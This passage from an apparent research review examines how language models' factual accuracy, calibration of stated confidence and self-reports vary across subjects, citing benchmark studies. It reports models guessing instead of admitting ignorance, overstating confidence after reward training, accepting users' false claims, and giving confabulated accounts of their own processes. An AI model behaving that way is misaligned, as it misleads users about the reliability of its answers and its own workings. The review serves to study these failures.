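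Comparing one model's results on different kinds of question is more informative. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a well-defined answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, for an average of under $3 each. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the same model guessed wrongly on 51% of the recall questions it could not answer correctly.

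Fifty problems is a small sample, and a model that solved 91% of such problems would still get at least 49 right about one time in 20. But even 91% would be remarkable. The contrast with factual recall shows that a question's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. Few people could do the physics at all, while a lawyer could find the county named in an old judgment in a few minutes.

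Law contains the same contrast. A lawyer may ask a model to recall a case, or may supply the documents and ask for a memo based on them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2 on assignments of the second kind, where work containing a material hallucination gets no credit. The announcement doesn't give the pass rates, so Astra's could still be low. Astra leads at this work but guesses on most of the recall questions it can't answer, and a single score for "law" would hide that difference.

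Accuracy can also vary between tasks within medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on written descriptions of ten medical situations. The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance, in only 56.3%. Members of the public who consulted the same models about the same situations identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. They often left out details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the reply. Newer models may do much better, but high accuracy on complete written cases still wouldn't show how well patients would do with a model's help.

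News is difficult because it is recent, and because an answer can mislead without containing a false statement. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters judge about 3,000 answers from four popular assistants. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Major accuracy problems, such as outdated or invented details, appeared in 20%, and serious problems with sources appeared in 31%. Because the 45% figure includes more than factual errors, it is not an error rate in the sense used for physics.

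The cleanest comparison is between languages, because researchers can translate the same questions. Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for 29 languages in *MMLU-ProX* and found gaps of up to 24% between widely used languages and those with little written text online. AA-Omniscience can't measure these gaps, since all its questions are in English and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. A model's high score in health may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of its health answers in Yoruba.

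### Facts and beliefs

Questions about the same fact can differ in difficulty, depending on whether they ask about the fact itself or about someone's belief. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) collected 50 true sentences in each of ten disciplines and wrote a false version of each. For example, "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994" became "QR codes were invented in the UK in 1994." They put each of these 1,000 sentences into 13 kinds of question and gave the resulting 13,000 questions to 15 models.

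One kind of question had the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is always yes, whether p is true or false. The models got 92.1% right when p was true but only 54.4% when it was false. For example, when a user told GPT-4o that they believed cracking their knuckles would give them arthritis and then asked whether they believed it, the model replied that this could not be determined. When the false belief was held by someone called James or Mary instead of the user, the models were right 80.7% of the time.

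The models' reply was wrong, because the user had just said what they believed and the researchers offered "yes", "no" and "undeterminable" as answers. But the models may have misread the question. People rarely ask what they themselves believe, so a model could reasonably treat the question as a request to check whether the belief is right. That reading is less natural when the question is about James, which could explain part of the difference.

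The journal version of the study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2025, covered 24 models. It reports the following accuracy on false beliefs:

| | User's own belief | Someone else's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 52.5% | 79% |
| Newer models | 62.6% | 95% |

The newer models had nearly solved the problem for other people's beliefs but not for the user's own. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step, fell from over 90% on the user's true beliefs to 14.4% on false ones. Since the models did well with other people's beliefs, a general inability to understand belief is unlikely to explain the gap. More probably, they treated a user's false belief as a mistake to correct. All of these models are older than today's leading models, so the gap may have changed considerably.

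The opposite failure is to accept a user's false claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) wrote a false version of each of 3,462 facts and presented it to 18 small open models in 19 phrasings. The models were more likely to accept a command such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" than a statement such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London." Larger models accepted the falsehoods less often than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions accepted them less often than those with only pre-training.

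When asked what someone believes, a model should report the belief even if it is false. Training that improves answers to factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, may make a model worse at this. A counsellor who uses a model to summarise a client's beliefs therefore can't infer from its factual accuracy, however high, that the summary will be accurate.

### How often a fact appears in the training text

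The first reason accuracy differs between subjects is that some facts appear far more often in the training text than others. Each time a fact appears, training makes the model slightly more likely to produce it, and a fact that appears in many wordings becomes easier to recall from a new question. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by counting the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an older open model, got about 25% of the questions right when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

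Well-documented facts might also be easier for some other reason, so the researchers trained a smaller model with and without certain documents. Removing the documents lowered its accuracy on the related questions, which is good evidence that the documents themselves improve accuracy. This also explains why a model may know less in a language with little written text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in 2025 that rare facts put a lower limit on how often some models err. Their proof covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and uses an idea from Alan Turing about estimating how much one hasn't seen.

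Suppose a small training text mentions Ana's birthday five times, Ben's three times, and Cal's and Dee's once each. Two of the ten mentions, or 20%, are of birthdays that appear only once. Turing's idea is that this share estimates the chance that the next birthday mentioned in the same kind of text will be one that hasn't appeared before. If many facts have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all, and the model can't know those. If it imitates its training text faithfully, it will give a date anyway, because text that mentions a birthday usually gives the date.

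The full result says that, with at least 99% probability:

> error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those in the training text, and is zero for a model that is perfectly calibrated in this sense. For birthdays E is 364. Suppose that s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero:

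> 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 ≈ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18

The model must then get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. The corrections are small with so many examples, so the minimum error rate is close to the share of facts that appear once. That share differs between subjects. It would be low for national capitals and high for the outcomes of minor court cases, so the same training would leave a model much less reliable about the cases than about the capitals.

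The result applies only to models straight after pre-training, and to questions asked as often as they appear in the training text. A model could avoid errors by saying "I don't know" to everything without contradicting the result, because its δ would be large. The result also doesn't apply to arithmetic or spelling, which follow rules. So it explains why models tend to invent birthdays after pre-training, but it doesn't show that a finished product has to invent them.

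### Why models guess when they don't know

Missing knowledge explains why a model can't give the right answer. Whether it then guesses or abstains depends largely on what developers reward. A test that gives no credit for abstaining encourages guessing, but a penalty for errors can change that. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs k points, and the model's answer has a probability q of being right. Its expected score for answering is:

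> q − k(1 − q)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an error loses k points, and abstaining scores zero. If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is q − k(1 − q), which is above zero only if q is greater than k/(1 + k). AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each error, so a model should answer only if it is more likely than not to be right. Jackson and colleagues consider reducing the penalty to half a point, which would lower that threshold to one in three. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its penalty, so that the model can work out how sure it must be to answer. A penalty of nine points, for example, would set the threshold at 90%.

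No single confidence threshold for answering suits every subject. A person doing a crossword loses little by trying a wrong word, but a judge may sanction a lawyer who cites an invented case. A model that uses the same threshold for both will guess too often for the lawyer or too rarely for the crossword solver. To follow a threshold well, a model must also be able to estimate which of its answers are likely to be right, and that ability may vary by subject.

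In 2025, most models tested on AA-Omniscience guessed far too often by the test's own standard. Only three of the 36 scored above zero, which means that most gave more wrong answers than right ones, even though they were told to admit ignorance. A model that never answered would have come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues call a limitation of their scoring, since such a model is useless.

Models have since improved a lot, which suggests that much of the guessing was avoidable. Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Google's improvement was larger. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on the test, with 53% of answers correct, but had a hallucination rate of 88%. Less than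 a year later, Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%. Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the questions by then, but that could hardly explain so large a drop. The scores don't show how the companies lowered their rates, and newer models don't always do better, since a later OpenAI model had a rate of 59%.

### Training where a computer can check the answer

In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can replace human raters, so developers can train a model on an enormous scale by letting it try each problem many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. For most questions in history or medicine, nobody has written a program that can tell a good answer from a bad one.

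DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built two models from the same pre-trained model. It trained the second, R1, much more heavily on problems with answers that a computer could check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the two:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 39% | 80% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 25% | 30% |

The extra training roughly doubled the model's score in mathematics but added only five points on factual questions. We should expect this if practice at reasoning helps a model work things out but can't supply a date it never learned. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because R1's training also included written examples and human preferences, but these are unlikely to explain why the two gains differ so much.

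The same explanation fits GPT-6 Astra's results in physics. A well-defined calculation has one right answer, which a model can derive from principles that appear throughout its training text. Physics research also involves choosing which question to ask, and there are no known correct answers to check that choice against.

### Inherited and live correction

These causes have different remedies. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, offers a way to predict which remedy should help with a given question. The paper mainly distinguishes corrections that people or computers made before the model's training ended from corrections that can still affect the answer.

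Textbooks contain fewer errors because people check them, and a model trained on textbooks inherits some of that accuracy. A model trained against a program that checks arithmetic also keeps some benefit from those checks. But after training ends, a new discovery or a changed price can't affect the model's weights. It can affect an answer only through what Reynolds calls a live route, which is something available when the model answers, such as a search engine, a measuring instrument or a person who reviews the answer.

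Whether the corrections a model inherits from its training text make it more accurate also depends on what people were correcting for. A model trained on propaganda learns from text that its writers revised many times to make it more persuasive. User ratings have a similar weakness when users can't check the facts.

A check made while a model is working can correct an error only if five conditions hold. Take a model that writes a program and then runs it. First, the relevant facts must reach the system, which happens when the program runs. Second, the system must be able to detect a mismatch, for instance through a failed test. Third, the check must not repeat the model's mistake, as it would if the program and the test were based on the same misreading of the task. Fourth, the error message must be specific enough to show what went wrong. Fifth, the system must be able to use the message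 to improve the program in time.

Reynolds uses this account to predict what each remedy should and shouldn't improve.

| Remedy | Should help with | Should do little for |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web or a document store | Recent events, quotations, sources | Facts that nobody has recorded |
| Calculators and running code | Calculations and programs | Questions that the tool or test doesn't cover |
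| Images and other sensory input | Recognising what is in view | Precise measurement |
| Trying several times and taking the most common answer | Inconsistent reasoning | Facts missing from the training text |
| Ratings from users | Helpfulness and tone | Errors that raters can't spot |

### Do the predictions hold?

There is strong evidence that search improves accuracy when the answer has been recorded somewhere. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA's questions correctly from memory, while a version with web search answered 90% correctly. The size of the improvement suggests that most of the errors came from missing facts rather than poor reasoning. Search should help even more with facts that change, such as who won yesterday's election, because a model's training data may predate them.

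But search helps only if the system finds the right record and uses it properly. According to Reynolds, the stored copy may be out of date, or the search may return only half of the relevant passage, or a passage that resembles the question in wording but not in substance. All these failures are easy to imagine in law, where one judgment can overrule another and two cases on different points can use almost identical language.

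*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial research tools that search legal databases before they answer. GPT-4 without a database hallucinated on 43% of about 200 questions, and the specialised tools on between 17% and 33%. One tool applied a standard for abortion restrictions that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tools are now several versions old, but the pattern agrees with Reynolds's account, because supplying the text of a case does not ensure that the model will take into account later rulings that affect it.

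Similarly, the broadcasters' study of news found that ChatGPT still named Francis as the current pope several months after his death, even though it could search the web. Its training text had mentioned Pope Francis many times, and a web search can correct an outdated answer only if the system runs one. Familiar facts that have recently changed may therefore be riskier than obscure ones, because neither the model nor the user has an obvious reason to check them.

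DeepSeek's results support another of the predictions. Training with automatic checks greatly improved the answers that such checks can cover and barely improved the rest. These results are also the best of the group for testing Reynolds's account, because they cover both the questions the remedy is supposed to help and other questions, so they can show whether it fails elsewhere.

Reynolds proposes a fuller test in medicine. Researchers would write some questions that a published guideline answers and others that require a current measurement from a particular patient. They would give a model a search tool, a measuring tool, both or neither. Search should mainly improve answers to the first group, and measurement should mainly improve answers to the second. If search alone improved both groups equally, the account would be wrong. So far Reynolds has only tried the analysis on simulated data,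 which can't show how real systems behave.

A successful medical test would not rule out a simpler explanation, that models do better when they have the information a question requires. Reynolds accepts that this explanation predicts the same result. The two explanations differ more in what they predict about checking. Suppose two checkers are equally accurate and receive the same information, but one comes from the same family of models as the system it checks and tends to make the same mistakes. Reynolds predicts that the checker from a different family will catch more errors. If only information mattered, the two should do equally well, unless a checker's independence counts as part of the information it adds.

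Users can apply the practical advice without settling that dispute. A search is likely to help with the minor treaty if a historian has put its date online, while asking the same model ten times may only produce the same wrong year each time. It helps to give a calculation to a tool that can run it. If nobody has published the cousin's birthday, search won't help, and the best a model can do is say that it doesn't know.

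Reynolds also suggests that these routes could help with the generality problem by showing which answers to group together. A model's answers about case law from memory would then form one group and its answers using a current legal database another, even if the questions were identical. This grouping would be more principled than "law" because it rests on how errors get corrected, and researchers can describe it before they see which answers are right. It would still put famous and obscure cases together when the model answers from memory, so we would also need to consider how often each case appears in the training text.

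## Does a model's stated confidence show where it is weak?

A user who can't tell whether an answer is right can still ask the model to state its confidence. If stated confidence were lower wherever models were weak, users would know which answers to look up.

Early results were encouraging. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. These estimates were also good, and they improved when the model first considered several of its own attempts. Models could also learn to predict whether they would know an answer, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

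Research of this kind often measures confidence by token probabilities. Chatbot users normally can't see those and have to rely on how confident the model says it is. Studies of stated confidence in later models have had much more mixed results.

### Overconfidence in recent models

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six companies to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of about 98 but was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Across the six companies' models, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) had a stated confidence above 80, and only 15 had a stated confidence below 50.

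Post-training probably contributes to this. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that models trained to imitate examples tend towards calibrated confidence, while training for rewards makes them overconfident. The incentive created by reward training resembles the one that makes models guess.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, which penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones:

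> Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)², where the result is 1 if right and 0 if wrong

Lower scores are better. A model that gets 70% of four-option questions right but always states 100% confidence scores 0.30. Someone who picks at random and always states 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19. Several of the 15 models were reasonably accurate but still scored worse than this random guesser would. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models scored better than the human tester, but one person's results are weak evidence of how models compare with people.

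A user who knew that a stated confidence of 98 meant an 82% chance of being right could adjust for it. But to choose which answers to check, the user would still need confidence to be reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested whether six leading models could judge an author's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence also differed greatly between models, so a confidence score was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. However, this is one unusual task, and confidence might be a better guide to correctness in medicine or law.

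### Confidence in six groups of subjects

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli 2026) compares subjects directly. Cacioli gave 33 models 1,500 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, with 250 from each of six subject groups. The models answered each question with a letter and a confidence from 0 (pure guess) to 100 (certain). Cacioli calculated each model's AUROC in each group.

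| Group | Mean AUROC | Models for which it ranked first | Models for which it ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

A right answer therefore had higher confidence than a wrong one about three times in four on applied questions, and about two times in three in formal reasoning.

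The rankings at the top and bottom of the table are unlikely to be due to chance. When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, the applied group came first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science each ranked in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. The order in the middle is uncertain, and so is the applied group's lead over factual recall.

Models' confidence was most informative on the applied questions, where their average accuracy was lowest, at 83%. Accuracy was highest in the humanities, at 92%. Cacioli suggests that applied questions, on subjects such as law and medicine, often depend on a specific fact, and that having or lacking the fact may leave a clear trace inside the model, whereas a formal problem allows plausible steps towards a wrong answer. This is a hypothesis, as the study didn't examine the models' internal states.

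Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest spread in AUROC across subjects. It scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong science answers, though a user who knew only the overall figure would expect it to be a fair guide.

### How far to trust these results

Individual models' profiles, such as Gemini's, barely replicate. Cacioli split the questions randomly into halves and calculated each model's six scores on both. If a model had stable strong and weak subjects, its scores on the two halves should rise and fall together, but the typical correlation was only about 0.16. The models' overall scores were much more consistent between halves, with a correlation of 0.87.

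The main reason is probably a shortage of errors. A model that gets 95% of 250 questions right has only about a dozen wrong answers to compare with the right ones, and one model's humanities score was based on three errors. Gemini's gap may be real, since the margins of error around its two scores don't overlap. But its profile is also the most extreme of 33, which makes it the most likely to be partly due to chance, and the test stopped after 981 questions.

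Scores for how informative a model's confidence was were no more closely related between subjects in the same group than between subjects in different groups, with an average correlation of 0.17 in both cases. The six groups are therefore better treated as convenient collections of subjects, and the average for natural science may not hold for physics or biology alone.

The results also don't carry over to a test that asks in another way. Twenty of the models had taken Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), which has a model answer a question, such as whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger, and then keep or withdraw its answer. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.00. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on the battery, yet its stated confidence on MMLU had a good AUROC of 0.769. Three of Google's Gemma 3 models passed the battery's validity check but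 had AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.565 on MMLU. The two tests also used different questions, so we can't tell whether the questions or the way of asking mattered more.

One model's profile in the study's first version was a mistake. When Cacioli's software couldn't find a confidence value in a reply, it filled in 50. It did this for 980 of the 1,500 replies from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, and the first version treated those values as the model's own. As a result, the model's confidence appeared highly variable and almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.530. Without the filled-in values, its AUROC is 0.800, though the remaining 518 questions aren't a random sample. Cacioli corrected the error and says that releasing the raw replies made it possible to find.

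The averages across models are more dependable than any single model's profile. They suggest that a rule such as "accept every answer above 90" will work less well for science than for law, but a chemist can't use them to choose a model.

### Fewer errors or better warnings

A newer model can get a higher AUROC without giving better warnings. Suppose an old model answers 100 questions. It gets 80 right with a confidence of 90, 10 wrong with a confidence of 95, and 10 wrong with a confidence of 60. Each right answer has a higher confidence than half of the wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5.

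One successor gets the ten overconfident answers right and changes nothing else. Another repeats all 20 old errors but gives each a confidence of 60. Both now have an AUROC of 1, the first because it answers more questions correctly and the second because its stated confidence is a better guide to its errors.

Cacioli looked for both kinds of improvement by tracking the questions that an older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70.

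| Older and newer model | Overall AUROC | Errors corrected | Change in confidence on remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 35.0% | −7.9 |

Gemma improved mainly by making fewer errors. On questions that Gemma 4 got wrong but its predecessor got right, Gemma 4's average confidence was still about 91. Claude improved partly by stating lower confidence when it was wrong, though that confidence only fell from 89 to 81, which most users would still find reassuring.

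Gemma's gain came from questions it had learned to answer, so the gain gives little reason to expect Gemma to report low confidence on harder questions that it hasn't learned to answer. Claude's lower confidence is better evidence of an ability that might carry over to harder questions, though Cacioli tested both models only on MMLU.

### Difficulty ratings in an economics exam

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) gave 38 models 60 unpublished problems in graduate microeconomics, each with one verifiable answer. In separate conversations, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between rating and accuracy was −0.185. Models did worse on problems they rated harder, but the ratings account for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy (0.185² ≈ 0.034).

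Akimitsu also wrote a version of each problem with a red herring, an added passage that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. The table divides the problems into four groups by the model's rating of the original version.

| Rating of the original | Accuracy on the original | Accuracy with a red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 67% | 49% |
| Second quarter | 68% | 53% |
| Third quarter | 59% | 49% |
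| Hardest quarter | 38% | 32% |

The models could pick out the hardest problems, but even without a red herring they failed a third of the problems they rated easiest. Adding a red herring also lowered accuracy the most on those problems, partly because accuracy can't fall on a problem the models never solved. They never solved 42% of the problems in the hardest group, compared with 14% in the easiest.

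On average, the models rated the versions with red herrings 0.18 points easier than the originals, but got them wrong more often. The difference in ratings is only marginally significant (p = 0.071), so it is safer to conclude that the red herrings didn't raise the difficulty ratings than that they lowered them.

A difficulty rating differs somewhat from a statement of confidence, because a model might correctly rate a problem as hard for most people and then solve it. The ratings also came without any attempt at a solution, whereas a user usually asks how confident the model is in an answer it has already given. The study is good evidence against using such ratings to decide which economics problems to give a model, but weaker evidence about confidence stated after an answer.

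### Self-knowledge shown by choices

A model's statements of confidence may reflect what people typically write about being sure. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore studies what models choose instead of what they say, as psychologists do with animals. In its Delegate Game, a model sees how often a teammate answers correctly. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many correct answers as possible as a team. If the model has a usable signal of what it knows, it should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

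A model might also delegate questions that merely look hard. Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and human difficulty ratings, and measured how closely delegation followed the model's accuracy on an earlier test. Many of the 17 models showed some self-knowledge, but the highest correlation was about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. It reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman compared delegation with the spread of the model's token probabilities, which may be closer to the internal signal.

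The models often misjudged difficulty from a question's surface features. For example, several delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

In an earlier report on the game, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, much of the apparent difference between subjects was due to question format. Eight of 11 models gained from delegating on multiple-choice reasoning questions, but only two did on short-answer factual ones. When the researchers swapped the formats, several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded, and performance on the reasoning questions fell.

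In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model hears that its earlier answer was wrong, without seeing that answer, and has to give a different one. It can do this reliably only if it can anticipate what it would say. Because any change of wording can change an answer, Ackerman compared the result with a neutral request to answer again:

> score = (rate of change when told it was wrong − neutral rate) / (1 − neutral rate)

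A model that changed 20% of its answers after the neutral request and 50% after hearing it was wrong would score 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman could rule out other strategies, such as adding randomness, on both sets of questions for only three models, all from OpenAI.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, give direct evidence that an internal signal affects what models choose. They altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with confidence, and the model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed confidence down and on 7% when they pushed it up. But a model can act on a signal that isn't accurate. When they gave GPT-4o the option to abstain and urged caution, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions,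 and its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything.

### Is it knowledge of itself?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that behaviour alone can never establish introspection in a strong sense. A model uses its internal states for everything it does, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody thinks this shows that it is monitoring itself. For strong introspection, they want evidence from inside the model of a separate process that represents the one doing the task. Their experiments re-examined two other designs, but their argument also applies to Ackerman's games. Ackerman also accepts that the controls may have missed some surface clues.

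Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, offer a more damaging explanation. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six tests, then compared the replies with the results. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about what was hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Once the researchers adjusted for overall accuracy, a difference in confidence between two models barely predicted which would do better. For example, the average judgement of all the models predicted Claude 3 Haiku's success on general knowledge better (AUROC 0.750) than Haiku's own repeated judgements did (0.622).

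Mathematics looked like an exception, but Moran and Whiting read the models' reasoning and found that some models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, had tried to solve it. This isn't the self-knowledge the researchers were looking for, but it may still be useful to a user, because a failed attempt is a good reason for low confidence. For the same reason, confidence stated after reasoning may be more useful than a quick estimate.

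Other evidence suggests that models have little private knowledge of their own accuracy. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a stronger model was better than a weaker model at predicting which of the weaker model's answers were right. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that a model's own internal states gave a small advantage in predicting its accuracy on facts, and none in mathematics.

Confidence that reflects only how hard a question is for most models can still be useful, just as a teacher who has never met a student can say which exam questions most students fail. But it can't reveal a weakness specific to one model, such as a gap in its knowledge of Portuguese tax law.

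### When stated confidence supports an answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities, and concluded that models make a richer evaluation of their answers than simply registering how fluently they produced them. This doesn't establish that the extra information is about whether the answers are true.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

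That gap alone proves little, because if a model gives every answer above some level of confidence, its confidence will predict its choices better than it predicts correctness. For four models, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (a typical AUROC of 0.64), but it was no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was correct (0.49). This test is less conclusive for models that reason at length, because the probability of their final token captures little of their uncertainty.

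*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found a similar weakness when it asked models to rate answers. The models were only about six points more confident in the correct answer than in a plausible wrong one, and they favoured their own answer on questions they had got wrong. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traced some stated confidence to training examples that express certainty rather than examples about the subject.

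We can calculate how much a statement of confidence should change a user's mind. The odds that an answer is right are multiplied by how much more often the model states such confidence when right than when wrong:

> new odds = old odds × (share of right answers with this confidence / share of wrong answers with this confidence)

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80. Even if every right answer did too, a score above 80 would multiply the odds that an answer is right by only about 1.4 (1 / 0.72). This would raise an 80% chance of being right (odds of 4 to 1) to about 85% (5.6 to 1). High confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip a check. Low confidence can be much more informative, because models state it so rarely.

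A model's stated confidence can be a better guide to its accuracy where someone has tested it. Suppose a law firm checks 2,000 of a model's answers about contract clauses and finds that the model was right 98% of the time when it stated at least 95% confidence, and 70% of the time otherwise. A reliabilist can then say that the firm's lawyers are justified in believing the high-confidence answers about similar clauses, whether or not the model has any insight into itself. The firm would have to test again if it changed the model, the wording of its request or the kind of clause.

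Someone who asks about an obscure treaty usually has no such record. If the model answers 1683 and then says it is 95% sure, the 95% may come from the same tendency that produced the date, in which case it is not independent evidence that the date is right.

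## Which of a model's reports about itself can be believed?

Besides stating how confident they are, language models say how they would act, what they prefer, why they gave an answer and sometimes how they feel. Some of these self-reports are much easier to check than others. We can check a model's prediction of its own answer by asking it the question, but nobody has an independent record of how a model feels.

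### What counts as introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a report that shows introspection. Atkinson and colleagues also use the first two, accuracy and grounding. A report is grounded if a change in the state it describes would have changed the report. If a model calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because developers trained it to say so, the report is accurate but not grounded.

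The third criterion, internality, requires the state to affect the report through a route inside the model. A model may write several strange replies, read them back and conclude that a user has tricked it into misbehaving. That conclusion doesn't meet the criterion, because the model drew it from text that anyone could read.

The fourth is metacognitive representation, which means that the model represents that it is in the state before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The report is true and has an internal cause, but the model could have produced it without representing the thought as a thought.

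In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a less demanding definition, under which a report is introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. They rule out Gemini's description of how it wrote a poem about elephants. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing, and it most likely imitates what human writers say.

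They do accept a report about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Gemini was told that it had such a setting, and estimated that the setting was "relatively low" because its recent replies had been consistent and focused. The setting was low. It had affected the replies on which Gemini based its estimate, so the setting and the estimate were causally linked.

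Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this counts too much as introspection. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake. You can then say correctly whether you have a fever, and your fever helped cause your answer, but you found out only by reading a thermometer. Song and colleagues require privileged access, a way of learning about one's own states that is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same effort. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behaviour.

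Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when asked for a factual one they reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models that saw only the request and the sentence, and none of them beat chance.

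The stricter definition is more useful to someone who wants information. If a model has no privileged access to a state, its report of that state adds nothing that another model couldn't work out from the same text.

A report can still be reliable without any introspection. If developers train a model to name the company that made it, the model may be right every time, and a reliabilist can say that users are justified in believing it. But such reports don't follow changes in the model. If another company takes over the model and forgets to retrain it, the model will go on naming the old company. Training can also leave gaps. When simply asked to estimate its sampling temperature, Gemini usually replied that it didn't have one.

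### Predicting its own answers

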